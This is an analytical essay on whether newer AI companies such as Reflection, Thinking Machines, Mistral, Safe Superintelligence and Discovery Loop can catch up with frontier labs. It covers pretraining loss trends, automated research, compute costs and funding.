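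Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It has also suggested a cooling-off period of several days, during which it would keep a newly trained model out of AI capability research. These safety measures would also help late entrants. A rival that kept working through a six-week pause could shorten its lag by up to six weeks.

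### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. When Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, he wrote that AI could conceivably bring rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, calculated the sevenfold acceleration by plotting the loss of 13 of these models against release date and fitting two connected straight lines. The first line falls by about 0.022 a year and the second, which starts in February 2026, by about 0.156. Suppose a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 42%. A year of progress at the old rate would raise that to 43%, and a year at the new rate to 49%. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute.

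Automated research could explain the change, but so could a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president described Spud, the base model finished around March, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI made a one-time improvement by fixing its problems, applying two years of ordinary human work at once and then using chips it already had.

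Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures aren't corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced longer tokens, the lack of correction would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden.

Even if automated research caused all of OpenAI's acceleration, we would still need to know how fast its rivals improved, preferably on the same test, to tell whether they were falling behind. Microsoft is the only late entrant with published results on OpenAI's test. Its models' loss on that test fell by 0.059 between the launch of its first reasoning model in June and the announcement of MAI-Base-2 in October, or about 0.16 a year, the same as OpenAI's new rate. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and Microsoft may have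 finished the first one well before June, which would lower the rate. Still, this comparison gives no sign that OpenAI was widening its lead.

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so their results can be compared only as rough percentage changes. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before 2026 and a little under 20% a year afterward. Anthropic's fell by about 6% a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Between April and November 2026, it fell at an annual rate of about 9% for released models, or 17% if unreleased models are included. Anthropic sped up far less than OpenAI, mainly because its loss had already been falling much faster than OpenAI's.

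In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found a similar pattern in Epoch AI's capability scores. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The lead changed hands because the doublings came at different times. He suspects that Anthropic's was just the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year late. If so, a lab that adopts a major method late can still get most of the benefit, which is encouraging for entrants.

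Loss also leaves out the effects of post-training, which can outweigh a difference in loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index. According to 机器之心, METR noted that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated as sharply as its pretraining.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens when AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Their central quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible.

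They modeled AI progress, not a race between companies, but their reasoning extends to two labs. Let S be a lab's software efficiency, E its accumulated research and c its compute:

S = E^r, and E grows at a rate of c × S

Suppose two labs have equal compute, share nothing, and start six months apart. The second lab then goes through the same stages as the first, always six months later, whatever the value of r. But the efficiency gap between them can grow or shrink, depending on r. If efficiency is initially tripling each year, the leader starts out about 1.7 times as efficient as the follower. Four years later, it is nearly six times as efficient if r is 1.2, but only 1.3 times as efficient if r is 0.8.

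Automated research can thus widen a lead in capability without increasing the follower's delay. But the delay grows if the follower has less compute. A lab with half the leader's compute moves through the same stages at half the speed, so it falls another month behind every two months.

The equations leave out what companies gain from each other through published methods, distillation and hiring. They also assume that research output is proportional to compute, but some experiments take weeks however many chips a lab has. The equations are more useful for showing what the argument depends on than for forecasting. For a startup, a shortage of chips looks like a bigger problem than starting late.

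### Tools for sale and the knowledge to use them

Entrants can buy much of what they need to automate research. Claude and GPT models write code and run experiments for anyone who pays, and a new company can download open-weight models such as GLM or Kimi and run them on its own chips. The leaders' advantage in tools is therefore only a few months. But an entrant that follows the leaders' terms of use may have to automate its research with open-weight models, which are further behind.

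The events of 2026 also suggest that late entrants can still catch up. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot all came within three points of the top of the Intelligence Index between August and October. Three of them then dropped sharply when Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, so catching up may have been harder than the earlier scores suggested.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognize, understand and use outside knowledge depends mostly on what it already knows. This helps explain why companies with access to the same tools and papers get such different results. A company's own research leads to discoveries and also helps it understand other people's. If this is right, extra spending on licenses, papers and star advisers will achieve little until the company has a team doing related work, and a company that waits too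 long may not recognize what it is missing.

Dierickx and Cool (1989) argued in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that a firm cannot buy some assets, such as research know-how, and has to build them up over time. Building them faster costs disproportionately more, which they called time compression diseconomies. They gave the example of a business student who cannot learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice the teaching. Suppose the know-how a firm gains each year is proportional to the square root of its spending that year. To gain the same know-how in half the time, the firm must spend four times as much per year, or twice as much in total.

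A firm without absorptive capacity, the prior knowledge it needs to learn from outside work, can spend a great deal and learn almost nothing. Time compression only makes it more expensive to catch up quickly, which a rich enough entrant can accept. xAI and Moonshot fit the idea of time compression, since xAI rose faster than Moonshot but spent far more.

AI models could weaken both effects. They give a new company a good deal of published knowledge from its first day, and many copies can work in parallel. But they have not been trained on the leading labs' unpublished results, and they cannot make a long training run finish much sooner.

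### Five companies still trying

The companies in the table all have experienced founders and at least $1 billion. More recent funding may have changed some of the valuations.

| Company | Founded | Major funding round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | €1.7 billion, September 2025 | €11.7 billion |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | $2 billion, October 2025 | $8 billion, then $25 billion by April 2026 |
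| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | $2 billion, April 2025 | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Not announced |

None of the next contenders was among the top seven companies on the Intelligence Index in early September, so any score they had then was at least 12 points below GPT-6 Astra's.

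Reflection's attempt to catch up is the best documented. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the company, which took 31 months to release its first open-weight model, Beam. According to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), Reflection agreed in June to rent $6.3 billion of computing from SpaceX, which also builds competing models, and added a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius in July.

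Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Reflection put unusual effort into reinforcement learning. Over four weeks, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). That is about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million to $35 million at $4 to $5 an hour, or roughly 30 cents an attempt. This estimate excludes the ordinary processors that ran the practice environments.

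Reflection trained Beam with a reward for finishing tasks in fewer tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that carelessly penalizing token use produces a model that gives up, because doing nothing is the shortest answer. Reflection addressed this by giving Beam a very large amount of practice. Artificial Analysis said early signs suggested Beam would be among the most token-efficient open models at its level.

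Reflection's Beam model is well below the frontier. In Reflection's own tests, it scored about the same as Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had already replaced in August. Eleven days after Reflection released Beam's weights, the best downloadable model was 26 points behind the leader on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. If Beam had been scored by then, it was at least as far behind.

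Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, moved faster, releasing its first model, Inkling, after 17 months with help from Moonshot's open model. Inkling also fell short of the frontier. The company has lost co-founders to Meta and OpenAI, which is a serious problem if its absorptive capacity depends mostly on a few people.

Mistral, a French company, has been trying to catch up for three and a half years, longer than any of the others, but has had too little compute to succeed. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. In October, Nathan Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of Mistral's best.

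Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop are harder to assess because they are betting on research before products. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the company's $3 billion went further than it seemed because larger labs use so much of their compute to serve customers. His point is reasonable, but even a tenth of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would exceed everything Safe Superintelligence had raised by then.

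Discovery Loop comes closest to testing whether automated research can help a small company catch up. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports that the company, which he founded after leaving Google, has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and software. He claims that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. The company has published no compute figures or model scores. Its $1.2 billion in funding would cover about nine days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

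If Dean is even partly right about productivity, 43 people could do the work of several hundred, but they would still need chips to run the experiments their agents propose. Discovery Loop may also do well without a frontier model. Its stated goal is to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and specialized systems might be enough for some of those.

### The price of one frontier model

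A single frontier training run takes less compute than many outsiders assumed. McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions that took more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that the run Anthropic has postponed will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

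The table assumes chips run at a third of their peak speed. It prices an H100 at $3 an hour and a GB200, which is about two and a half times as fast, at $4.

| Training run | Operations | Cost on H100s | Cost on GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | $250 million | $135 million |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | $760 million | $400 million |
| Anthropic's postponed run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | $3.8 billion | $2 billion |

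Any company in the previous table could pay for the final training run in the first row, but the experiments cost much more. If the final run takes a tenth to a fifth of a lab's research compute, developing a model like Fable 5 costs $2 billion to $4 billion on the newer chips, excluding salaries and training tasks. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. An entrant that needed three times as much compute for the same result would pay $6 billion to $12 billion. Reflection's $7.3 billion in chip rental deals is in that range, though it will use some of those chips to serve customers.

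As methods improve, a late entrant can train the same model with less compute, but by then the model is no longer at the frontier. Nesov estimates that methods discovered in 2026 could already reproduce Fable 5 with a third of the compute.

Staying at the frontier costs far more than reaching it once. Renting as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would cost about $17 billion a year at the GB200 price. If Reflection's deals last three years, they would pay for about a seventh of that capacity. No startup in the table has announced funding close to what Anthropic's capacity would cost, so each would have to raise several times as much as it has so far, probably before it has a competitive model.

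The low figure for a training run also means that entrants can afford to copy a known method, but finding one that the leaders haven't published takes years of work by experienced people with access to chips. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the frontier's progress up to early 2025 to compute, while McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic has a policy reason to stress algorithms because it wants regulation to cover smaller training runs, but such rules would also cover more of its own models, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

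### A living in the second tier

A company can sell useful models without being near the frontier, and this costs far less than reaching it. Pretraining a model the size of Amazon's Ergo costs around $25 million, and a reinforcement learning run like Beam's costs about $30 million. Even if the experiments cost ten times as much as both runs combined, the total would be around $600 million, and all five companies have raised that much.

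Some customers have good reasons to buy such a model. Open weights let a bank or a government agency keep its data on its own machines, and many American and European organizations would rather not depend on a Chinese developer. Reflection has agreements to supply the US Departments of Energy and War. Beam's license, Apache 2.0, also puts fewer conditions on businesses than Meta's.

Beam's efficiency could matter as much as its nationality. Marshall gives the example of a model that costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens to fix a bug, so the fix costs 2 cents instead of 3. Each token of Meta's Muse Spark Open takes about 1.8 times as much computation as one of Beam's. But Reflection's chart of scores and token use leaves out DeepSeek, probably its toughest competitor on cost.

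Open models are difficult to make money from because cloud companies can download them and sell access without paying the developer. Four providers offered Muse Spark Open at $4.25 per million output tokens on its first day. A developer that earned a profit of $1 per million tokens would have to sell two quadrillion tokens to recover $2 billion. That is enough for 20 billion coding tasks of 100,000 tokens each, all sold before a better free model replaced the developer's own.
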